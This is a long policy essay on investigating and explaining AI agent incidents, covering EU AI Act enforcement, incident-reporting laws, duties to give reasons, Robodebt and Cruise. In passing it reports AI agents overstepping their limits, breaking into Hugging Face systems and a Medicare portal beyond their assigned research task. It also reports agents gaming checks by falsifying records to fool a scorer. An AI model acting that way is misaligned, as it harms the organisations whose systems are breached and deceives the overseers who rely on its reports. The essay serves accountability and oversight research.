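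The Omnibus also put some systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. These are systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) they are based on, with exceptions such as border control and the administration of justice. If the housing office bought its agent ready-made from the company that developed the model, the AI Office would supervise the company, and a national authority would supervise the housing office. If a small firm had built the agent on another company's model, the national authority would supervise both the firm and the housing office. A tenant who complained to the wrong body could lose months, because the AI Office may take up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will use its powers.

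The AI Office can begin with a simple request, which a company may ignore, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Office can also issue a formal decision, which the company must obey. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff, with police help if somebody obstructs them. The Office can also order a company to give access to an AI system, explain it, and keep all the data needed to check compliance, and it can hire independent experts to help.

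A company that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so its penalty could reach €5 million a day. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum is about €1.1 billion.

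The power to order explanations is the closest of these to the right to a truthful answer that Loi and Spielkamp thought auditors needed. It makes inventing a story about a late payslip risky. It does much less about honest mistakes, such as an engineer asking the model for its reasons and forwarding an unfaithful answer in good faith. The AI Office should therefore ask what evidence supports an explanation and use its access to the system to test the explanation.

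Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can also get documents through the national authority, which must fetch them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the tenant suspected that the agent had looked up her nationality, the commission could request the agent's records this way. But it can get only documents created or kept under the Act, and these would not show a lookup that nobody logged.

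### Testing the model itself

The Commission has separate powers over the companies that develop general-purpose models. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can request the documentation that the Act requires them to write, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge a developer without reliable information about what its models can do and how it trained them.

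When that information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate "systemic risks", risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists may prompt such an evaluation.

For these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can also inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation, and ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This covers much of what Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors, and unlike METR, the Commission doesn't need the developer to invite it.

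The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them, so the precaution is reasonable. But if a developer later disputed the result, it would have no record of its own to check. The Commission should keep a complete log of each evaluation and let the developer's outside experts examine it in any proceedings.

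Independent experts can run an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. When choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the developer being evaluated, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This addresses the worry about investigators who want to be invited back. It may also count against some of the best candidates, because most people who have examined unreleased models did so under an agreement with a developer. The Commission can still hire them, because the regulation only requires it to take such contracts into account.

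These powers are better suited to assessing a model's general risks than to investigating one event. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires a developer to preserve a retired model so that someone can rerun it. Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The Act might not have covered that model anyway. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission had no power to evaluate a model used only inside the company. The Commission might answer that the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, but Sol ran only a small share of the agents.

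### Requests so far

The Commission sent AI developers its first binding requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine them for misleading answers. In September, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC didn't have to wait for a law about AI, because general laws against unfair and deceptive practices let it compel companies to produce documents and answer questions. But those laws don't tell a company which logs to keep, so the records investigators need may not exist.

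Financial regulators have more experience of inspecting automated decisions, because they already supervise firms that use them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, has published a supervisory toolkit for AI, summarised in a law firm's bulletin on Mondaq. IOSCO suggests that supervisors consider how complex a system is, how closely people oversee it, and how much harm it could do to clients and markets. It lists recordkeeping among the areas to examine. It also warns that an agent's goal may drift from the one its firm deployed it for, and that complexity can make the causes of an incident harder to diagnose.

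IOSCO's account of human oversight helps establish on whose authority an agent acted. It orders systems by how much they involve people. At one end, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to use it. Next come systems that act only if a person approves, then systems that act unless a person objects. At the other end, the system acts without involving anyone, as the housing agent did.

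If an agent needs approval before it acts, the regulator can look for a record of that approval. If it acts unless somebody objects, there may be no response on record, and the silence could mean that the supervisor agreed, was away, or never saw the message. The firm would need to record when it alerted the supervisor, whether the supervisor opened the alert, and how long they had to respond. Otherwise it could claim that a supervisor had authorised any action that nobody stopped.

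The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked at what firms do in practice and, on 19 October 2026, published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, with 20 short case studies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). The FCA proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI.

The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge decisions. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in documentation and auditability. Case studies can't show how common these gaps are, but the finding is plausible, because a firm that never formally approved a use of AI will have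 no record of what it approved.

Many firms could have this problem. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered the full 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed AI agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made. The results describe only the firms that replied.

The FCA now plans to work with firms, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), it will cover agents' identity, their delegated authority, accountability and how they carry out transactions. Identity and delegated authority correspond closely to the questions of which system acted and on whose authority. A firm could answer much of both questions from a register that listed each agent's version, its permissions and the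 person responsible for it. The register would have to keep old entries, since a regulator needs to know what an agent was allowed to do on the day it acted. An activity log would show whether the agent had stayed within its permissions.

A firm's own register won't help when the agent belongs to a customer. Suppose an agent logs in to a bank with a customer's password and moves £5,000 from her savings into a risky fund. The bank's records show a valid login and a valid instruction. When she complains, the bank can't tell whether she told the agent to do this, allowed it to invest up to £500, or only asked it to compare funds. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes guidance telling firms to prepare for customers who use agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. If the bank had asked for the agent's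 mandate before moving the money, it would have a record of the mandate made before the dispute gave anyone a reason to misremember it.

### A permanent investigator, on the model of aviation

The AI Office, the FTC and the FCA can all punish the companies they investigate. In US aviation, the NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates airlines and manufacturers. A permanent public investigator for AI could work the same way. At present, the main alternative for a serious incident is an inquiry that the developer agrees to, such as the one at OpenAI.

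A public investigator could compel evidence. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, and it decides for itself what to investigate. At OpenAI, an investigator with such powers could have asked how the behaviour arose in training, traced the agents' activity past the company's cut-off date, and ordered the company to keep the model runnable.

The voluntary inquiry was faster, however. Wijk and colleagues arrived nine days after OpenAI realised what its agents had done, and published their report four weeks later. The NTSB took twenty months to complete its final report on the Tempe crash. It can publish preliminary facts and urgent recommendations much sooner, but an AI developer may release several new models before a final report is ready. An AI investigator would therefore have to publish in stages, or its reports would mostly describe systems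 that are no longer in use.

Witnesses also need protection. International aviation rules bar states from releasing witness statements or cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. An engineer who switched off a safeguard is more likely to admit it under such a rule. The AI Office offers no similar protection. Its inspectors can record what staff tell them, and it may use the information only to enforce the AI Act, which includes fining their employer. A private investigator can promise confidentiality, but a court may be able to order it to hand over its notes.

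The protection works partly because aviation investigators don't assign blame. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. American law also bars the NTSB's final reports from lawsuits for damages. Courts can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, so that victims keep some benefit from the inquiry.

This division would be harder to apply to an AI agent. The times of its actions are facts, and a recommendation to change its training is analysis. But an agent's goal has to be inferred from the facts, and that conclusion may be what the court most needs. Hugging Face, for example, might want to show that the agents knew they were outside their task. If the law kept the investigator's conclusion out of court, Hugging Face would need its own expert to read 1,300 transcripts. Since an agent, unlike an engineer, doesn't need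 encouragement to be candid, a workable rule might protect what witnesses said but let the court use the evidence about the agents' goals.

Staffing may be the hardest problem. Few people can investigate the training of a large model, and developers can pay them far more than a government usually does. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but this is subject to the normal budget process, so the guarantee is weak. The AI Office can recover the costs of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, but only afterwards. An investigator whose income depended on finding violations would also be hard to trust as neutral.

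The NTSB gets some of its expertise from manufacturers and operators, which it lets join an investigation as parties. They supply technical staff who work under its direction, but it keeps out lawyers and people who represent claimants. An AI investigator would probably have to do the same, because nobody knows a training process as well as the people who ran it. It would also need enough specialists of its own to notice when the developer's engineers were steering it towards a cause that suited the developer. Groups such as METR could supply some of these specialists under contract to the public body, bringing their experience of voluntary inquiries to investigations from which a developer couldn't withdraw.

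On balance, there is a good case for having a public investigator examine incidents as serious as the Hugging Face attack, mainly because the developer would no longer choose the questions. The investigator would need a clear threshold for which incidents to take on. Large aircraft rarely crash, but METR counted 44 incidents at four companies in one report, and a public office can cancel thousands of subsidies in a month. An investigator that tried to examine all of these would finish very few. The tenant would still have to rely on ordinary regulators and tribunals, and on what the housing office is required to tell her.

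## What must a public body that uses such a system tell the people affected?

A public office that takes away somebody's benefit usually has to tell them why, even if software or an AI agent made the decision. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, describes the duty to give reasons as a pillar of administrative law and points out that controls on public power developed around human decision-makers. A clerk who decides a case can normally write down their own reasons, but an office that leaves the decision to an agent has to find out what happened before it can explain the decision truthfully.

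The office has to account for the decision, and its letter to the tenant is the first version of that account. If she appeals, the tribunal will usually start from that letter.

### What a statement of reasons contains

Countries differ over when an authority must give reasons. English law imposes no general duty to give them, but statutes require reasons for many decisions, including those about homelessness. Australian federal law is unusually clear about what written reasons must contain. Where a statute requires them, the authority must set out its findings on the material facts, refer to the evidence for those findings, and give its reasons for the decision.

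In the housing case, the findings are the three monthly incomes and the evidence is the three payslips. In its reasons, the public body has to state the rule and explain how the findings satisfy it, not just give a conclusion such as "Your income is above the limit".

An authority's reasons for a decision can be short. In a 2004 planning case, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, said that the reasons must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and how it resolved the main issues in dispute. They don't have to discuss every point raised.

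The tenant needs this much because she has to decide whether to appeal, and on what grounds, before she sees the office's file. She might argue that the office misread a payslip, or that the rule doesn't allow averages, but she can't choose between these arguments if the letter says only that she is over the limit. A good letter can also prevent a pointless appeal, since she would probably not bring one if it listed three correct figures, all above 2,100.

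### Reasons first offered in court

An authority that loses confidence in its original reasons for a decision may try to defend it with better ones. England's Court of Appeal considered this in a 1995 case involving Westminster council, which had refused to house a man named Ermakov. He said that relatives had harassed his family out of their home in Greece. In its refusal letter, the council said it couldn't confirm the harassment. After Ermakov went to court, an official swore that he had accepted Ermakov's account, but had refused because the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece anyway.

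The court rejected the new reason. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, but not normally to replace them. In exceptional cases, it may also use that evidence to correct or add to them, for example if somebody left out a word. The EU's courts are similarly strict with EU institutions, which usually can't make up for a missing statement of reasons by supplying one during the lawsuit.

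American courts reach much the same result through different reasoning. In 1943, the US Supreme Court held that it could not uphold an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission on grounds the commission had not relied on when it made the order. The commission reconsidered, came to the same decision on new grounds, and won in 1947. So an authority can change its reasons, but it has to make the decision again.

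On any of these approaches, the housing office would have trouble defending the cancellation with the late payslip. It could start again and propose to end the subsidy on that ground. The tenant could then explain why the payslip was late, and somebody would have to decide whether to cut off a household over a missed deadline. If the office raised the payslip only in its defence, it would skip these steps.

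Courts are more forgiving when a new decision would have the same result. If the third month's income had been 2,130, the rule would have required cancellation, so an American court could decline to send the case back.

### The right to an explanation in European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right that applies to companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

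A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information, but the company sent nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

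The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company has to give it concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand the decision well enough to contest it. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

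The word "actually" rules out rationalisations. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference. A housing office would break the same rule if it said a late payslip had caused a cancellation when the real cause was an average.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell somebody how far different data would have changed the result. The housing office could truthfully tell its tenant that the agent would have kept her subsidy if her third month's income had been 1,910 or less, because her average would then have been no higher than 2,100. This explanation is much more useful with the rule printed next to it, because the tenant could then see that her actual figure of 1,980 was already below the limit and that something was wrong. Without the rule, she might conclude that she had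 earned 70 too much.

CK also wanted to check that what the company told her was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she would need her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. She would also need a list of the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't promise her all of this. Some of it concerned other people, and Dun & Bradstreet said some of it was a trade secret.

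When a company makes such a claim, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

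This is a sensible compromise, but CK may have to trust a judge to check material she can't see, and the judge may need an expert to understand it. A housing office should rarely need the procedure, because the subsidy rule and the tenant's own income are not trade secrets, though its supplier might have some about how it built the agent.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made by software alone, but an office can't always avoid it by having a clerk sign each letter. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

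Article 86 of the AI Act makes the signature less important. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give them this right.

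Article 86 appears to have become applicable on 2 August 2026, along with the Act in general, because it is not in the chapter that the July 2026 amendments postponed. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which applies to benefit decisions only from 2 December 2027. A tenant who invoked Article 86 before then would probably face the objection that no system yet counted as high-risk. The extra time for older systems could delay her right further. She would do better to rely on the GDPR and national law, which already apply.

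### A Dutch ruling on assumptions

Data-protection law can't help when the disputed figures aren't about a person. The Dutch government used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would add to protected nature areas, and authorities relied on the results when granting permits. Environmental campaigners who challenged permits for livestock farms could see the program's results but had no good way to check how it had produced them.

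In May 2017, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions in AERIUS fully, in good time and on its own initiative. Otherwise the program would be a black box to the people affected, who could not effectively contest a permit, and a court could not properly review one.

The ruling addresses a kind of error that letters about single cases may not reveal. Somebody chose to have the housing agent average three months of income, or failed to prevent it. If the office had to publish its agent's choices and assumptions, it would have to include "we compare average income with the limit". A tenants' association could then object before anyone lost a subsidy.

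### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, made the housing agent's mistake on a national scale. The government wanted to recover overpaid social security. Justice Beach of the Federal Court describes the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The scheme spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a longer period to get an assumed income for each fortnight, then compared this with what the person had reported at the time. If the person didn't explain the difference, the scheme raised a debt.

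Suppose a student earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of a year, 13,000 in all, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the second half and truthfully reported no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to 500 dollars a fortnight. Under the scheme, she would appear to have left 500 dollars unreported in every fortnight on benefits, and she would receive a request for repayment.

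The law required the government to use her actual income in each fortnight, because the benefit was meant to support people when they had little or no income. The Commonwealth later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. According to Beach, it had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them.

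The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times reprinted its overview in *Report* (2023). Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

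The Commission also reported that Robodebt's designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to recipients to make them respond online. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients, and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online. Recipients had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

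Some recipients logged on and confirmed the total their employer had reported, because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would average that total and use the result to raise a debt. A recipient who had reported honestly every fortnight might have struggled to work out what she was accused of getting wrong.

Some people appealed anyway, and a federal tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme continued despite these rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies. A successful appeal removed only that person's debt, and others with identical debts had no easy way to learn of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-instance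 decisions on social security, and that the department report significant rulings to its most senior official. Giving people good reasons for a decision helps them appeal, but the authority also has to act on the rulings made against it.

The Commission recommended that automated decisions have a clear path to review, that departmental websites explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the business rules and algorithms. iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* that the government responded by pointing to its earlier agreement to draft a right, similar to the European one, to request meaningful information about automated decisions.

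The government settled a class action in 2021 for about 112 million dollars. The Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. The documents supported allegations that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars on top of the first settlement.

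### Why a list of influential inputs is not enough

When asked to explain a result, software developers often use programs such as LIME, which can list the inputs that most influenced it. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* argues that explanations produced afterwards are too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions, and that a right to explanation is workable only if people can interpret the model itself.

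Robodebt shows that telling people which inputs influenced a decision would not be sufficient. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could follow. A list of influential inputs would have accurately shown that the debt depended on the income the employer had declared, but not that the law required a different calculation.

For the housing agent, such a list could be misleading. An average gives each of the three months equal weight, so the list would show only three incomes with equal influence. The subsidy rule also depends only on those three figures. A reviewer would see that the agent had considered exactly the information it should, and might approve the cancellation.

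A public body has only the powers the law gives it. To show that a decision was within those powers, it has to identify the power it used, state the conditions for using it, and show that the facts met those conditions. A list of inputs does none of this, though it can help answer another legal question, whether the body took something improper into account, such as the tenant's nationality.

An office that can't establish why its agent reached a result can instead use the agent to find files that deserve attention, and have an official or a small conventional program apply the rule to each one. The decision would then rest on steps the office can state truthfully. This works for a rule about three monthly incomes, but is much harder for a decision that calls for judgement, such as whether a child is at risk. For that kind of decision, an official would have to form a view of the case and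 be able to defend it without referring to the agent's recommendation.

### Drafting the letter

When the tenant complained, the housing office could have answered with a proper statement of reasons. A clerk would first write down the rule about each month's income, then the findings of 2,150, 2,240 and 1,980, citing a payslip for each. The next sentence would have to say that all three figures are above 2,100, but the clerk couldn't write that after just recording 1,980.

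The clerk would notice this only if the form followed the rule. If it followed the agent's calculation instead, it would have a single space for average income, and the clerk could enter 2,123 without noticing anything wrong. If Robodebt letters had followed the rule in the same way, each would have had to state what the recipient earned in a particular fortnight, but the only evidence on file would have been a total for a much longer period. This might not have stopped officials who had already ignored legal advice, but it would have given recipients something definite to dispute.

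An office could also ask a language model to write the letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) suggests that AI could be the ultimate tool for overworked officials who want recommendations to rubber-stamp, since one kind of AI can predict the result and another can write the reasons. It also considers thinking as a duty that officials can't delegate. A model told to justify a cancellation could easily write the paragraph about the late payslip, and the office would lose the benefit of having someone get stuck trying to explain the third month.

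The letter should also say who is responsible. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, lists six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*, including the reasons for a decision in non-technical language and who was involved in developing and managing the system. The tenant doesn't need the names of the agent's developers, but she does need somebody at the office whom she can call. Having found the mistake, the office should have sent her something like this:

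> We ended your rent subsidy on 3 March. We were wrong to do so, and we have restored it from that date. We have to end a subsidy when a household's income is above 2,100 in each of three months. Your payslips show 2,150 for November, 2,240 for December and 1,980 for January. The January figure is below 2,100, so we had no power to end your subsidy on this ground. An AI agent reviewed your file and ended the subsidy, and nobody at this office checked its decision. It compared your average income, 2,123, with the limit, but the rule does not allow us to use an average. By 28 March, we will pay you the money you have missed. We have stopped the agent from ending subsidies, and we are checking every case in which it did. We will write to any other household that lost money. If any of these figures is wrong, you can call Ruth Adler, who is responsible for this decision, on the number at the top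 of this letter. She can also send you a copy of your file, including the agent's record. If you disagree with the amount we pay you, you can appeal to the housing tribunal within three months.

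## What has to be communicated openly, and what may be withheld?

The housing office explained the cancelled subsidy to the tenant because she complained. Other people need information they don't know to ask for. A household about to apply for a subsidy may not know that an agent will review its file, and an organisation may not know that someone else's agent has broken into its computers.

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission made "explicability" one of its four principles for trustworthy AI. Under this principle, which isn't legally binding, organisations should openly communicate what a system is for and what it can do, and explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. The group accepted that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For those cases, it recommended other measures, such as making the system traceable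 and auditable, with more of them where a mistake would do more harm.

Explicability mostly concerns what an organisation says about its own system and decisions. AI agents have also made it important to report incidents that outsiders might never discover, and to keep messages between agents readable by people and traceable to a sender.

### Stating the purpose in advance

Suppose the housing office never published its agent's goal, and an investigator finds that the agent wrongly cancelled 300 subsidies. The office could say that it wanted the agent only to pick out files for a clerk, and that the supplier's software malfunctioned. It could instead say that the agent was meant to cut spending and did so. The investigator can infer from the 300 files what the agent was pursuing, but can't tell whether it departed from its assignment, because the office can still choose which assignment to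 claim it gave.

An investigator could settle this from a published goal, but only if the goal were specific enough for the system's behaviour to contradict it. If the office had announced that the agent ends a subsidy only when income is above the limit in each of three months, the cancellations would be a malfunction. If it had announced that the agent reduces overpayments, the agent did roughly what the office asked, and the office would have to defend the goal. An announcement that the office uses AI "to improve our service" would be consistent with both explanations.

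Developers should announce a system's capabilities and limits together. If Uber had been required to state, before testing on public roads, that its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, someone in Arizona might have asked whether one person watching the road was enough.

Publishing each assignment is harder for a general-purpose agent, which may get a new one every few minutes. Nobody would read thousands of them, and many would be confidential. The operator could instead publish the limits that apply to every assignment, such as a ban on getting around access controls, while keeping each instruction private and giving a hash of it to an outsider. An investigator could then check a claim that the agent did something its operator never intended, using the hash to confirm that the instruction had not been changed.

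Some operators object that openness helps people cheat. If a tax office published the exact pattern its fraud software looks for, people committing fraud would soon learn to avoid it. The office has good reason to withhold the pattern, but it can still disclose that the software looks for fraud and that an official checks every case. The EU's AI Act makes a similar compromise. Its database will show the public the intended purpose of most high-risk systems, but only authorities will be able to read the entries about policing and border control.

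### When a developer must report an incident

A regulator's power to request information is useful only if the regulator knows that there is something to ask about. Three laws therefore require companies to report certain incidents unprompted:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | Much the same developers |
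| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | Largely the same as California's |
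| Deadline | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Content | The article lists no fields, and allows an incomplete first report | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | Much the same as California's |
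| Start | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's start date is misleading because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those to December 2027 or later. California's law is therefore the only one of the three with much practical effect in 2026.

Article 73 requires a provider to investigate a serious incident, but the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. This restriction should be especially useful to investigators. In the housing case, the supplier couldn't quietly correct the formula and leave the auditors to test the corrected version.

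The reporting triggers are the weakest part of these laws. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that the EU duty doesn't cover an attacker taking control of an agent unless one of the listed harms follows. California's trigger for deception requires a developer to judge whether its own model has materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer who would rather not report has an incentive to find the risk small. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records to fool a scorer, and a developer could argue either way about whether that qualifies.

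A reporting trigger based on a plain fact would be harder to dispute. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, regardless of the harm. Extending this requirement to every instruction an agent disobeys would probably produce more reports than anybody could read. Developers could submit totals for those cases instead.

### What Cruise left out

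On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then drove on for about six metres with her underneath, because its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact and was trying to pull over.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. Its first reports described the impact but left out the dragging. Cruise staff also played a video of the crash to officials and relied on it to show what had happened. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The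 firm found no proof that they had intended to mislead the regulators.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA 1.5 million dollars and a California regulator 112,500 dollars. It also paid a criminal fine of 500,000 dollars under an agreement in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties total about 2.1 million dollars, which is small for a company that was spending hundreds of millions a quarter, and the suspension probably mattered much more.

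The omission concealed the part of the incident that revealed most about the software. A taxi that hits someone thrown in front of it may have had no time to stop, but driving off with her underneath shows that its software makes dangerous decisions after a collision, and every other car with that software has the same flaw. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the next month to change this behaviour. A form that asked what the car did between the first impact and its final stop would have made the omission much harder.

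### What incident forms miss about agents

Pustozerova and colleagues asked what such a form should contain when somebody attacks an AI agent. Two of them combined the views of 23 experts from universities and companies. They found that existing schemes for AI security incidents suit a system that receives an input and returns an output. An incident with an agent may unfold over many steps and involve several tools and other agents, in a combination that never existed during testing.

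Several of the proposed additions come in pairs. A report should state how much autonomy the agent had by design and how much it exercised, which tools were available and which it used, and which agents were supposed to take part and which did. If a research agent was supposed to read public statistics but instead broke into a server, a report that recorded only the design would describe a harmless web search and omit the break-in.

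They also want the report to cover what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, whose identity and permissions it used, who delegated the task to it, and what messages other agents sent it. Ezell and colleagues, whose list for AI agents was not designed for attacks, put less weight on these. Memory is especially important because an attacker can plant a false entry in March that changes a decision in October.

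The proposal is a collection of expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether such reports help investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory, and worry about the administrative burden. At least one item on their list, authentication tokens, needs care. These are the digital keys that let an agent into other systems, so a report containing a working token would give any reader the same access. An identifier for the token would serve nearly as well.

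Attackers could also exploit incident reporting, either by breaking into a company's agent purely to make the company disclose secrets in its report, or by planning an attack around information the form doesn't require. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should disclose. This fits the Cruise case, where the complete video was valuable but the written report was not.

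### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, one of its agents was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a portal that researchers normally use to get aggregate statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

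Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public |
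| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September. OpenAI had known for about four of the twelve weeks before it wrote. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Article 73 allows incomplete first reports for the same reason.

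Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is the best argument for a duty to report without being asked, because a forum can't question anyone about an event it doesn't know about. OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over 500,000 US dollars a day on the search.

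If the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 15 August to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and until 27 August to meet the 15-day deadlines in California and the EU. But the breach probably would not have triggered any of the three laws, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so a shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that in Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

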